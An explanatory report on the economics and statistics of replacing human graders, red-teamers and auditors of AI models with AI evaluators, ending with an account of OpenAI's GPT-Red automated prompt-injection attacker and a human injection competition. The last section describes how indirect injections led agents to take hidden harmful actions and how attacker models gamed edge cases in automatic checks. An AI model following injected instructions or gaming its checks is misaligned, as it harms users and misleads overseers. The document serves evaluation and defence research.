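# When AI Systems Replace Human Graders, Red-Teamers and Auditors of AI Models: Costs, Benefits and Limits

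## What human evaluators do and when replacing them pays

Companies that build AI models test them before and after release. People have done most of this work, in three jobs. Graders read a model's answers and score them, often against a rubric (a list of points that a good answer should contain). Red-teamers attack a model to find its failures before somebody else does. Auditors examine a model, or the company that developed it, and report a conclusion that others rely on.

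AI systems now do part of each job. An AI grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores another model's output. An AI red-teamer writes and sends attacks. An auditing agent designs scenarios, questions a target model over many turns and reports suspect behaviour. These systems are cheap to run. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared labels for hate speech on TikTok; a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents. Expert work costs far more. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can replicate AI research, put expert grading at $1,200 a paper, based on 12 hours of work at a notional $100 an hour. Building and checking an AI evaluator also costs money, as do its mistakes, so whether it is cheaper overall depends on which part of the evaluator's job it does.

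### The steps of evaluation work

Grading, red-teaming and auditing look unlike one another, but each breaks down into the same six steps.

| Step | Grading | Red-teaming | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Choose the skills that matter and what counts as a good answer | Choose the harms to look for and the attackers to imitate | Choose the behaviours, claims or rules to examine |
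| Building the test | Write questions and a rubric | Write prompts, arrange access to the model | Write scenarios, obtain access and documents |
| Running it | Collect the model's answers | Send the attacks, usually many times each | Question the model, inspect records |
| Judging the result | Score each answer | Decide whether the model failed, and how badly | Decide whether the evidence amounts to a fault |
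| Triage | Recheck flagged answers | Recheck apparent failures | Recheck suspect findings |
| Sign-off | Stand behind the score | Stand behind the list of failures | Stand behind the conclusion |

In triage, people review the items an AI grader has flagged to separate real failures from false alarms. Sign-off means that a named person or firm takes responsibility for an audit's conclusion.

AI systems and other software take over some of these steps long before others. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants in a public red-teaming event looked for behaviour that violated one model's documentation. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they had to send the same prompt many times to show that it was statistically likely to produce the bad result. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, automated the repetition. But no framework can determine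 which flaws are worth looking for, as CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in its account of the event. A team of judges also worked all weekend to evaluate every submitted report by hand.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers found gaps in the safeguards of the image generator DALL-E 3, including those against self-harm imagery and images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 use the testers' prompts to generate similar ones. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or rewritten the bad ones. AI systems therefore built, ran and judged the later tests, but only for kinds of failure that people had already discovered.

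Even within a single step of an evaluation, people and automated systems can be better at different tasks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same set of attack challenges. The automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that required a new idea.

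AI systems tend to take over runs of neighbouring steps partly because this can save checking time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps that a person does by hand or gives to AI. If checking one AI attempt takes a person *t* minutes and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t*/*q*, because the person repeats the request until it works. When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last output, so the expected time is the last step's *t* divided by the product of all the *q*'s.

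Their example has three steps, which take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. Checking AI's output takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units, and AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, the person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving all three to AI and checking only the final output takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, even though AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time.

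The model fits evaluation except for its assumption that whoever checks the last output can tell whether the chain succeeded. A person who sees only a final score of 92% cannot tell whether the questions were badly chosen or the grader passed wrong answers. A chain that builds, runs and judges a test saves the most human time, but it also hides the most from the person checking the result.

### The cost condition

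For a buyer who must choose between the two routes, the AI route pays when, per item,

**F/N + a + r × v + m × L + B < w + h × L + D**

An item is one answer, attack or scenario. The left side is the cost of the AI route and the right side the cost of the human route:

- **F** is the one-off cost of building the AI evaluator and validating it, and **N** is the number of items that share this cost.
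- **a** is the running cost, mainly what the model's provider charges.
- **r** is the share of items that people still review, and **v** is the cost of one review.
- **m** is the chance that an item contains a failure and the AI route misses it, **h** is the same chance for the human route, and **L** is the loss that one missed failure causes.
- **B** is the cost of not being believed: the repeat tests, outside reviews and lost customers that follow when people doubt a result because a machine produced it.
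- **w** is the wage cost of having a person evaluate the item.
- **D** is the cost of delay, since people usually take longer.

Most of the terms have precedents. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) add a model's running cost to separate prices for each second of waiting, each error and each time the model gives no answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) allows for a share of fixed costs and the wages of an expert who checks the output.

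The running cost of an AI grader is usually the buyer's smallest concern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language models tested as graders cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand pairs judged. By contrast, an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour.

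Human review can cancel much of the time AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates from GDPval's figures, which cover professional work rather than grading, that if an expert reads every output, reading time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, however good the output is. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of roughly 100 times. When the expert also redoes the outputs that fail, the GDPval paper's own figure is 1.12 to 1.39 times.

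L is the hardest number to estimate. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error ends in a lawsuit, which gives $333. The same passage opens with an estimate of about $1,000, and neither figure includes the harm to the patient. Such estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

B is just as hard to estimate, but a buyer can lower it by spending more on F. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, a developer that used an AI grader should state whether it validated the grader against people or another grader, and how well they agreed. Independence also helps. Ahmad and colleagues list reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest as a benefit of outside testers. An in-house AI evaluator can't provide this benefit just by being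 accurate.

As for D, there may not be enough time to use human evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that the nonprofit SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

The condition counts only what the buyer pays and leaves out costs to anyone else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) accepts that AI graders generally save researchers money, but asks who will bear the wider costs of using them over time, including the costs to the workers they displace.

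### How volume decides the matter

Suppose, for illustration, that building and validating an AI grader costs $200,000, and that grading each item then costs $1 with the AI or $25 with a person. Assume for now that both do equally good work, that nobody reviews the AI's output, and that delays and doubts about the results add no expense. For N items, the AI grader is cheaper when 200,000/N + 1 is less than 25, which happens above about 8,300 items. It costs $41 an item at 5,000 items, so the buyer should hire people, but only $5 an item at 50,000.

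Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find the same effect in computer vision. When each firm has to develop its own system, automation is cost-effective for tasks that make up only about 11% of the pay for work such systems could do. The share rises sharply when many firms split the development cost. They also find that the final gains in accuracy are disproportionately expensive, so the cheapest arrangement is often to automate part of the work and leave the rest to people. A ready-made AI grader also spreads its development cost across many buyers, though each buyer still has to validate it on its own kind of item.

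The calculation depends on AI evaluators doing the work as well as humans, and one recent result casts doubt on that assumption. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared current models' marks with those of teaching assistants on 56 student projects. On a 100-point scale, the average gap between model and assistant ranged from 13.9 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol, and every model was harsher than the assistants on average. The models worked from a slightly different rubric and without a report on how the projects' code ran, which may explain some of the gap, but it is still far too large to justify assuming equal quality.

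### Measuring whether quality is equal

The way to find out how good an AI grader is is to compare it with people. A human label is one person's judgement of one item, treated as the correct answer in that comparison. A calibration set is a set of items that both people and the AI grader have graded, which people use to measure the grader's errors and correct for them.

Suppose the calibration set holds 1,000 answers, and humans labeled 50 of them faulty. The AI grader flags 45 of those 50, so its sensitivity, the share of faulty answers it flags, is 90%. It passes 855 of the 950 sound answers, so its specificity, the share of sound answers it passes, is also 90%. But it also flags the other 95 sound answers, so about two thirds of its 140 flags are false alarms.

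Both kinds of error affect the cost condition. Having people review all 140 flagged answers at $25 each adds $3.50 per item and raises the break-even volume from 8,300 to about 9,800. The five faulty answers that slipped through matter more. If a careful human grader would have missed two, the AI route lets through three extra failures per thousand items while saving $20.50 an item before the fixed cost. Dividing the saving on a thousand items by the three extra misses gives about $6,800. If a missed failure costs more than that, the AI route does not pay at any volume. Lijo calls this number the break-even defect cost. A buyer can use it without knowing L exactly, as long as they know whether L is above or below it.

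The human labels are themselves uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and that their automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Even with a gap of only five points, they do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), where AI systems write research plans, two annotators graded 30 plans against yes-or-no questions and agreed on 88.4% of them; a third settled the rest. All the AI graders tested there leaned lenient, the opposite of what happened with the student projects, so a buyer cannot apply a correction from one task to another.

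A grader that is consistently too harsh is easier to correct than one that puts work in the wrong order. On the student projects, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked 41 points too low on average, but its marks correlated with the assistants' at 0.74, the highest of the seven models. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was only 6 points too low on the 50 projects it marked, with a correlation of 0.46. The buyer can use a calibration set to measure how harsh a grader is and add the points back, but this does not correct the order of the projects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a statistical method that likewise corrects an overall score. If the grader is accurate enough, the corrected score can be more precise than one from a small number of human labels alone, but the method does not identify which items the grader got wrong.

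### Substitution and complementarity

Cheap AI evaluation can reduce the human hours needed for the same evaluation (substitution). It can also raise the demand for human work, usually at another step (complementarity).

The grader in the example can either reduce or increase the number of human judgements. A company that used to have people grade 1,000 answers a month now needs them for only the 140 flagged ones. But at a dollar an answer, it may decide to have the grader check 20,000 a month, which leaves people 2,800 to review. At this flag rate, people make more judgements than before once volume exceeds about 7,100 answers a month. Their work also changes, because the clear cases are gone and they see mostly answers the grader flagged. Ahmad and colleagues also expect the work to get harder as models improve, because a person will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is.

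Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around complementarity in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so verification becomes the scarce input. They warn against relieving this scarcity by having AI verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. Their argument is theoretical rather than empirical, and it depends on verification staying expensive. That assumption seems weaker for checking a sum than for judging whether a model has deceived its user.

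They also worry about where future verifiers will come from if AI does the routine work that juniors used to learn from. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises a similar concern about red-teamers and argues for automation that leaves people room to build skills and make the important decisions.

Even if the need for human judgement grows, buyers may not pay for it. A buyer who trusts the grader too much will cut the reviews. Lijo tested something similar, using an AI reviewer in place of a person. When the reviewer was told that the system drafting a brief erred ten times less often than it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. One AI reviewer is weak evidence of how people behave, but Catalini and colleagues also predict less checking, for a different reason.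 A firm that skips verification keeps the savings, while others bear much of the risk.

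## Grading model answers: how many human labels are still needed

A company that skips human review must rely on the AI grader's raw score, the share of answers the grader marked correct. Unless the grader is perfect, that score is almost always biased, and buying more AI grades doesn't remove the bias. Human labels can remove it, so the saving from AI grading depends mostly on how many human labels the company still has to buy.

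### Correcting the raw score

In this section, unlike the last, a correct answer counts as the positive outcome. Sensitivity (q1) is therefore the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity (q0) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the raw score p is

**p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)**

The first part is the correct answers that the grader accepts, and the rest is the incorrect answers that it lets through.

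In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a running example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right. The grader accepts 45 of those and 15 of the wrong ones, so the raw score is 60%. If an improved model gets 95 right, its raw score is 87%, so a real gain of 45 points appears as 27. This grader overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it.

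Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

**θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)**

For the model with a raw score of 60%, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.50, the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The company doesn't know q0 and q1, so it has to estimate them from a calibration set graded by people. The formula then divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared this correction with another method, and the divisor there was about 0.44, which more than doubled the errors.

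Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers from six models, treated the users' votes as the truth, and used a tenth of the votes for calibration. Across 100 random splits of the data, GPT-4.1-mini's uncorrected win rates were wrong for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate two models of similar quality.

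This imprecision can make the corrected scores worse than the raw ones for ranking models. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the raw scores ranked the six models correctly in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in 46%. When the calibration set grew to 40% of the votes, the corrected scores did better, at 75% against 61%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the raw scores never ranked the models correctly, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. A company that only wants a ranking may therefore be better off without the correction if its grader is about equally biased towards every model, but it needs human labels to check this.

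The width of the interval also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then choosing the mix that gives the narrowest interval. If the grader in their running example accepts 80% of answers, the best split of 200 labels is, by their approximation, about 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers. But the company learns whether an answer is correct only after paying for the label, so it may have to buy extra labels to reach that split.

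### When people should just grade the answers

A company that needs human labels for calibration could instead leave out the AI grader and have people grade a random sample of answers. With k labels, the variance of that estimate (the standard measure of its imprecision) is θ(1 − θ)/k. If the k labels go into a calibration set instead, and AI grades are so cheap that their number has no limit, the only uncertainty left is about sensitivity and specificity. When both equal q, the variance of the corrected score is q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)², again divided by k. The AI route is therefore at least as precise when

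**q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ θ(1 − θ)**

The right side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the model gets half its answers right. The left side falls to 0.25 only when q reaches about 0.854, so a grader with a lower q has no advantage, whichever model it grades.

| Sensitivity and specificity (q) | True scores for which the AI route is more precise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | About 17% to 83% |
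| 0.95 | About 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | Just over 1% to just under 99% |

Measuring a rare failure rate requires an extremely accurate grader. If a model fails 1% of the time, q has to exceed about 0.99. Suppose q is 0.95 and the model gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong. The grader rejects nearly all of those 10, along with about 50 of the 990 correct answers. To estimate the 10 failures from the 60 rejections, the company has to know the grader's false-alarm rate very precisely. It would need about 5,900 human labels for calibration to match the precision of 1,000 labels used to grade the model directly. The rejections are still useful for finding failures, since people can check them one by one, as in the alignment audits described in a later section.

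Lee and colleagues measured how close current graders come to meeting the condition. They tested seven graders, from GPT-4.1-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca-13B, a small model from 2023. None met the condition, although stronger graders such as Opus 4.6 came closer. They also tested four graders on estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences between answers, and GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. They attribute the difference to the task, since the same grader can make fewer errors on easier comparisons. Newer models may now meet the condition on Chatbot Arena.

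### A better estimate from the same labels

The floor of 0.854 applies only to this correction. In another method, called prediction-powered inference, the AI grades every answer and people grade a random sample. The company then adds the average difference between the two grades in the sample (human minus AI) to the AI's overall average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

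A tuned version also adjusts how much weight the AI grades receive. If the AI grader is useless, the weight drops to zero, leaving an ordinary human evaluation. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the same human labels alone. The maximum saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the human and AI grades. Even with unlimited AI grades, the company still needs a share 1 − ρ² of the human labels to reach the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at most 25% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.9 saves at most 81%.

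Some algebra shows that the break-even condition holds exactly when ρ² is at least one half. So a grader that only breaks even under the Rogan–Gladen correction could halve the number of labels under the tuned method. For the model that fails 1% of the time, using the grader with q at 0.95 wastes many labels under the Rogan–Gladen correction but saves about 14% of them under the tuned method, which is still a small saving given the work of building and validating a grader.

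### What share of answers people should grade

AI grades do cost something, so the company also has to choose how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the cheapest mix for prediction-powered inference without the tuned weight. If people grade a random share r of the answers (the r of the cost condition in the first section), the best choice is

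**r = √[(AI price / human price) × disagreement / (variance − disagreement)]**

For right-or-wrong grades, the disagreement is the share of answers on which the AI grader and a person differ. The variance of the human labels is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the share of answers that people mark right. If the disagreement is close to or above the variance, the rule is to have people grade every answer.

Suppose a human label costs $20, an AI grade costs $0.05, the variance is 0.16 (a model that gets 80% of answers right) and the disagreement is 0.08. The price ratio is 0.0025 and the other fraction is 1, so people should grade 5% of the answers. With human graders alone, 1,000 labels would cost $20,000. The mixed method reaches the same precision with 10,500 AI grades for $525 and 525 human labels for $10,500, a total of $11,025, or 45% less.

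An AI grader 400 times cheaper than a person saves less than half the money, because almost all the remaining cost is the human labels the company needs to measure the gap between human and AI grades. The variance of that gap is half that of the human labels (0.08 against 0.16), so the company needs half as many labels for the same precision, however many AI grades it collects. Even a free grader would therefore save only 50%. The tuned weight would raise this limit to 56% if the grader erred equally often in each direction.

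The table keeps variance and disagreement fixed and changes only the prices. The first row uses the ratio in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as an AI grade. The second row uses the prices of the TikTok hate-speech labels from the first section.

| Trusted label's price as a multiple of the AI grade's | Share that people grade | Saving at equal precision |
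|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 22% |
| 83 | 11% | 38% |
| 400 | 5% | 45% |
| AI grades are free | Close to 0% | 50% |

Once AI grades are this cheap, a company gains more from a better grader than from a cheaper one. If it pays $0.40 a grade instead of $0.05 and the disagreement falls from 0.08 to 0.05, the saving rises from 45% to 54%.

### Sending hard answers to people

Random sampling wastes labels on answers that the grader almost always gets right. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also derive a rule in which an answer's chance of human review rises with the square root of the expected disagreement on it. People grade all of the most doubtful answers. The estimate remains unbiased because the company knows each answer's chance of review and weights the corrections to match, so a correction from an answer with a 10% chance counts ten times.

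Suppose the 8% disagreement in the illustration comes from 2% on one half of the answers and 14% on the other. People should then grade about 2.5% of the easy half and 6.6% of the hard half, and the saving rises from 45% to 54%. If every disagreement fell within one fifth of the answers, people would grade about 11% of that fifth and almost none of the rest, and the saving would be 88%.

These savings assume that the company knows in advance where the grader will go wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the quantities in their rules are impossible to know beforehand, and that graders' estimates of their own uncertainty are imperfect. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had a small model score the same answer several times and found that scattered scores were only weakly associated with wrong verdicts. The scatter scored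 0.60 at picking out wrong verdicts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested three ways of using the scatter to pass hard answers to a larger model and recommend none of them. It would probably be no better at choosing answers for people to check.

### Planning a study with both kinds of rating

Many evaluators use human labels only to check that the AI grader agrees with experts on a sample. If it agrees often enough, they discard the expert ratings and report the AI's. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) argues for keeping the expert ratings in the final estimate and deciding before the study how many expert and AI ratings to collect.

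Her calculation uses the number of ratings that a study with only human raters would need and R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings can predict. R² plays the same role as ρ² above. Suppose the human-only study would need 200 ratings and R² is 0.70. The evaluator could instead use 65 human ratings with 2,000 AI ratings, or 100 human ratings with 400 AI ratings. However many AI ratings the evaluator adds, the study still needs at least 60 human ratings, which is 30% of 200.

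Adding AI ratings saves few human ratings when R² is low. For a study that would need 100 human ratings without AI, going from 200 AI ratings to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if it is 0.8. R² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will be too small. If the true value in the first example were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings would be equivalent to about 126 human ratings instead of 200.

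Kim also considered varying the rate of human review by type of item. In one of her examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best allocation needs 94 human ratings, while a single rate for all items would need about 101 by the same formula. The largest saving among her cases was 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 for one group and 0.1 for the other. The saving was just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. These gains are much smaller than in the 88% illustration because the grader makes many errors in both groups. Sorting items by type is easy, but it captures only some of the benefit of knowing which answers are hard.

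### Graders no better than the model they grade

A company testing its newest model often has no better model to use as the grader. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the grader's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however many AI grades are used. A slightly weaker form holds when the grader gives scores on a scale instead of right-or-wrong verdicts.

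An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and the grader is also right 90% of the time. The grader then misjudges 100 answers, as many as the model got wrong. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and the company saves at most 44% of the labels. As the model and the grader both approach perfect accuracy, the maximum saving approaches 50% but never reaches it.

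Lee and colleagues' condition requires ρ² to be at least one half, so a grader in this position can at best do as well with the Rogan–Gladen correction as human labels alone.

A high agreement rate doesn't help much either. If a grader agrees with people on 85% of a model's answers, the model's raw score can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. Another model's score can be off in the opposite direction, so the raw scores reliably order two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. State-of-the-art models often differ by a few points at most. Dorner and colleagues conclude that ranking them without further assumptions would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

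The paper used GPT-4 to demonstrate the problem. GPT-4 was 84% accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its answers served as the answer key for Claude Sonnet and for several invented models, which were made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. This key reversed the ranking of the invented models. If a model correctly answers every question that GPT-4 does, and more, it disagrees with GPT-4 only on questions GPT-4 got wrong, so each further improvement lowers its score.

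The experiments used models from 2024 and rarely saved more than half of the human labels, doing so only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones. The theorem still applies to newer models because it concerns the grader's accuracy relative to the graded model's, and both have improved. The newest model is the hardest to grade with few human labels, since any other grader is likely to be weaker in some respects and a model that grades its own answers tends to repeat its errors.

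A weaker model can get around the limit if it has an answer key, a detailed rubric or a program that tests the answer, because marking against a key can be much easier than solving the problem. But experts have to write these aids, and their time counts toward F, the fixed cost of the AI route.

### Prices and agreement rates

AI grades have become much cheaper since 2023. *JudgeLM* (2023) put the cost of 100,000 judgements from GPT-4 at about $4,000, or 4 cents each. Lail and Markham, who work for the vendor Composo AI, list 2026 prices for GPT-5.4 of $2.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. At those prices, a grade that requires reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 costs 0.8 cents. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini would do the same for about 0.24 cents.

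Extra accuracy is cheap as well. Lail and Markham tested graders on RewardBench 2, where each of 1,753 questions comes with one good answer and three worse ones. The grader scores every answer from 1 to 10 and has to give the good one the highest score, with ties counting as errors. GPT-5.4 did this 71.7% of the time. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised that to 81.5% at five times the cost, and adding a sentence about what matters in that type of question raised it to 83.6%. With both changes, the best small model reached 85.8% for 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score per answer. Some of the improvement came from breaking ties, which averaging reduced from 20.4% of questions to 4.5% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark supplies its own right answers, so these figures don't show how well the graders would match a company's experts.

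GDPval reports 66% agreement between its grader and experts, close to the experts' 71% agreement with one another. If each comparison is a simple choice between two outputs that are equally likely to win, and errors in both directions are equally common, 66% agreement means a ρ² of about 0.10. Under the formulas, the grader could then replace at most a tenth of the human labels. A second expert's grades would do little better, with a ρ² of about 0.18.

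Much of this limit comes from disagreement among the experts. No grader, however good its judgement, can reliably predict one expert's verdict on an output that experts often disagree about. A grader could outdo the second expert only by predicting the average expert view more reliably than one expert does. When experts disagree this often, the company has to buy many human labels to get a precise average, whether or not it uses AI.

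A single agreement rate can also hide large differences within a task. Kim cites a study in which experts and AI graders assessed 21 aspects of empathic communication. Their agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who relied on the average would trust the AI too much on some aspects and too little on others.

The human labels may not measure what the evaluator thinks they do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* examines how researchers used SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. The original raters scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5, using a written definition of fluency. Three later studies tested AI graders against those ratings. One used the original definition with irrelevant material added, one used its own definition, and one used none. They also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A correlation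 between human and AI scores is hard to interpret when the two were given different instructions.

Sometimes most of the "human" labels come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a suite of 54 code-quality cases. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 labeled the other 39, as the paper acknowledges. For most of the suite, the paper's agreement rates therefore compare one model with another.

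### When the model changes

Developers often release new versions of a model, so they need to know whether they can reuse old labels. With prediction-powered inference they generally can't, because the method needs human labels on a random sample of the new model's answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction is better suited to reusing old labels. It uses them only to estimate sensitivity and specificity, so the calibration set can contain a different share of correct answers from the set being graded. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found that when the calibration set had 30% or 70% correct answers, its own method was off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within one point. Its own method was more efficient when the two sets had the same share of correct answers.

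Reusing old labels works only if the grader makes the same errors on the new answers as on the old ones. Lee and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail if answers change in length or style. It seems especially doubtful for a stronger model, whose remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. A company can test the assumption with a small batch of fresh labels before relying on the old ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, building limits on the grader's two error rates into the estimate.

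Having people grade every new release has its own problems. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, used human experts because it found them the best way to assess open-ended work, but it acknowledges that a different panel would have produced different results. The organisers also lose access to the experts over time, so adding newer models becomes infeasible unless they repeat the whole study.

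If the company only wants to know whether an update has made its model worse, it can often use far fewer human labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) has both versions answer every question and sends people only questions on which the answers differ. Matching answers are equal in quality, so if the versions differ on 5% of questions, the other 95% need no labels. An AI grader can help choose which differences people check first. A bad grader wastes some of the labelling budget but can't invalidate the result, because every difference keeps at least a minimum chance of human review. The method works best for classifications and other short answers, since two versions of a model seldom word a long answer identically.

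## OpenAI's automated red-teamer against human red-teamers

Long answers are hard to compare automatically, but a program can often check whether an attack worked. For example, if the aim is to make an AI agent send a private file to a stranger, the program can check the agent's actions to determine whether it sent the file. An automated red-teamer can therefore try thousands of attacks and learn from each result without waiting for a person to judge it.

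*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that gets an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In the indirect kind, the attacker hides the text in something the system will read, such as an email, web page or file. According to OpenAI's July 2026 post announcing the model, also titled *GPT-Red*, it succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

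### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with several defender models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each round went roughly like this:

1. The training program picked a task for a defender (researching a question on the web, for example), a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal.
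2. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, looked at the result and revised the draft. It could repeat this a limited number of times before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, such as those that changed something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earned nothing.
4. The defender met the final attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender carried out the harmful goal, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task.
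5. The training program updated both models.

Defenders had to finish their tasks, because otherwise they could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths made the attacker look for each one's weakness.

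This training needs a success criterion that a machine can check, because people couldn't judge so many attempts. The criterion also has to be right. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emoji and pictograms, and a program checked the defender's output for them. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. The attacker earned the reward even though this isn't a security failure. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such edge cases.

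Jailbreaks, which get a model to give help its developer has forbidden, are harder to check because the failure lies in the content of the answer. OpenAI scored them with rubrics that measured how close an answer came to the most harmful one possible. It also had to add filters against cheating, because an attacker could otherwise score well by supplying the harmful material itself and asking only for a translation. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and the comparison with human red-teamers covers only prompt injections.

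### What the 84% and the 13% measure

The human attacks came from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran in late 2025 and reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. A web page showed them the agent's conversation, the exact action they had to trigger and the agent's response to each attempt. They could try as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

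OpenAI built its own copy of this arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's post describes the 13% as the share of scenarios in which people succeeded, but the competition's data suggest that people did better. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and kept 109 against GPT-5.1 in total. Those attacks must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%.

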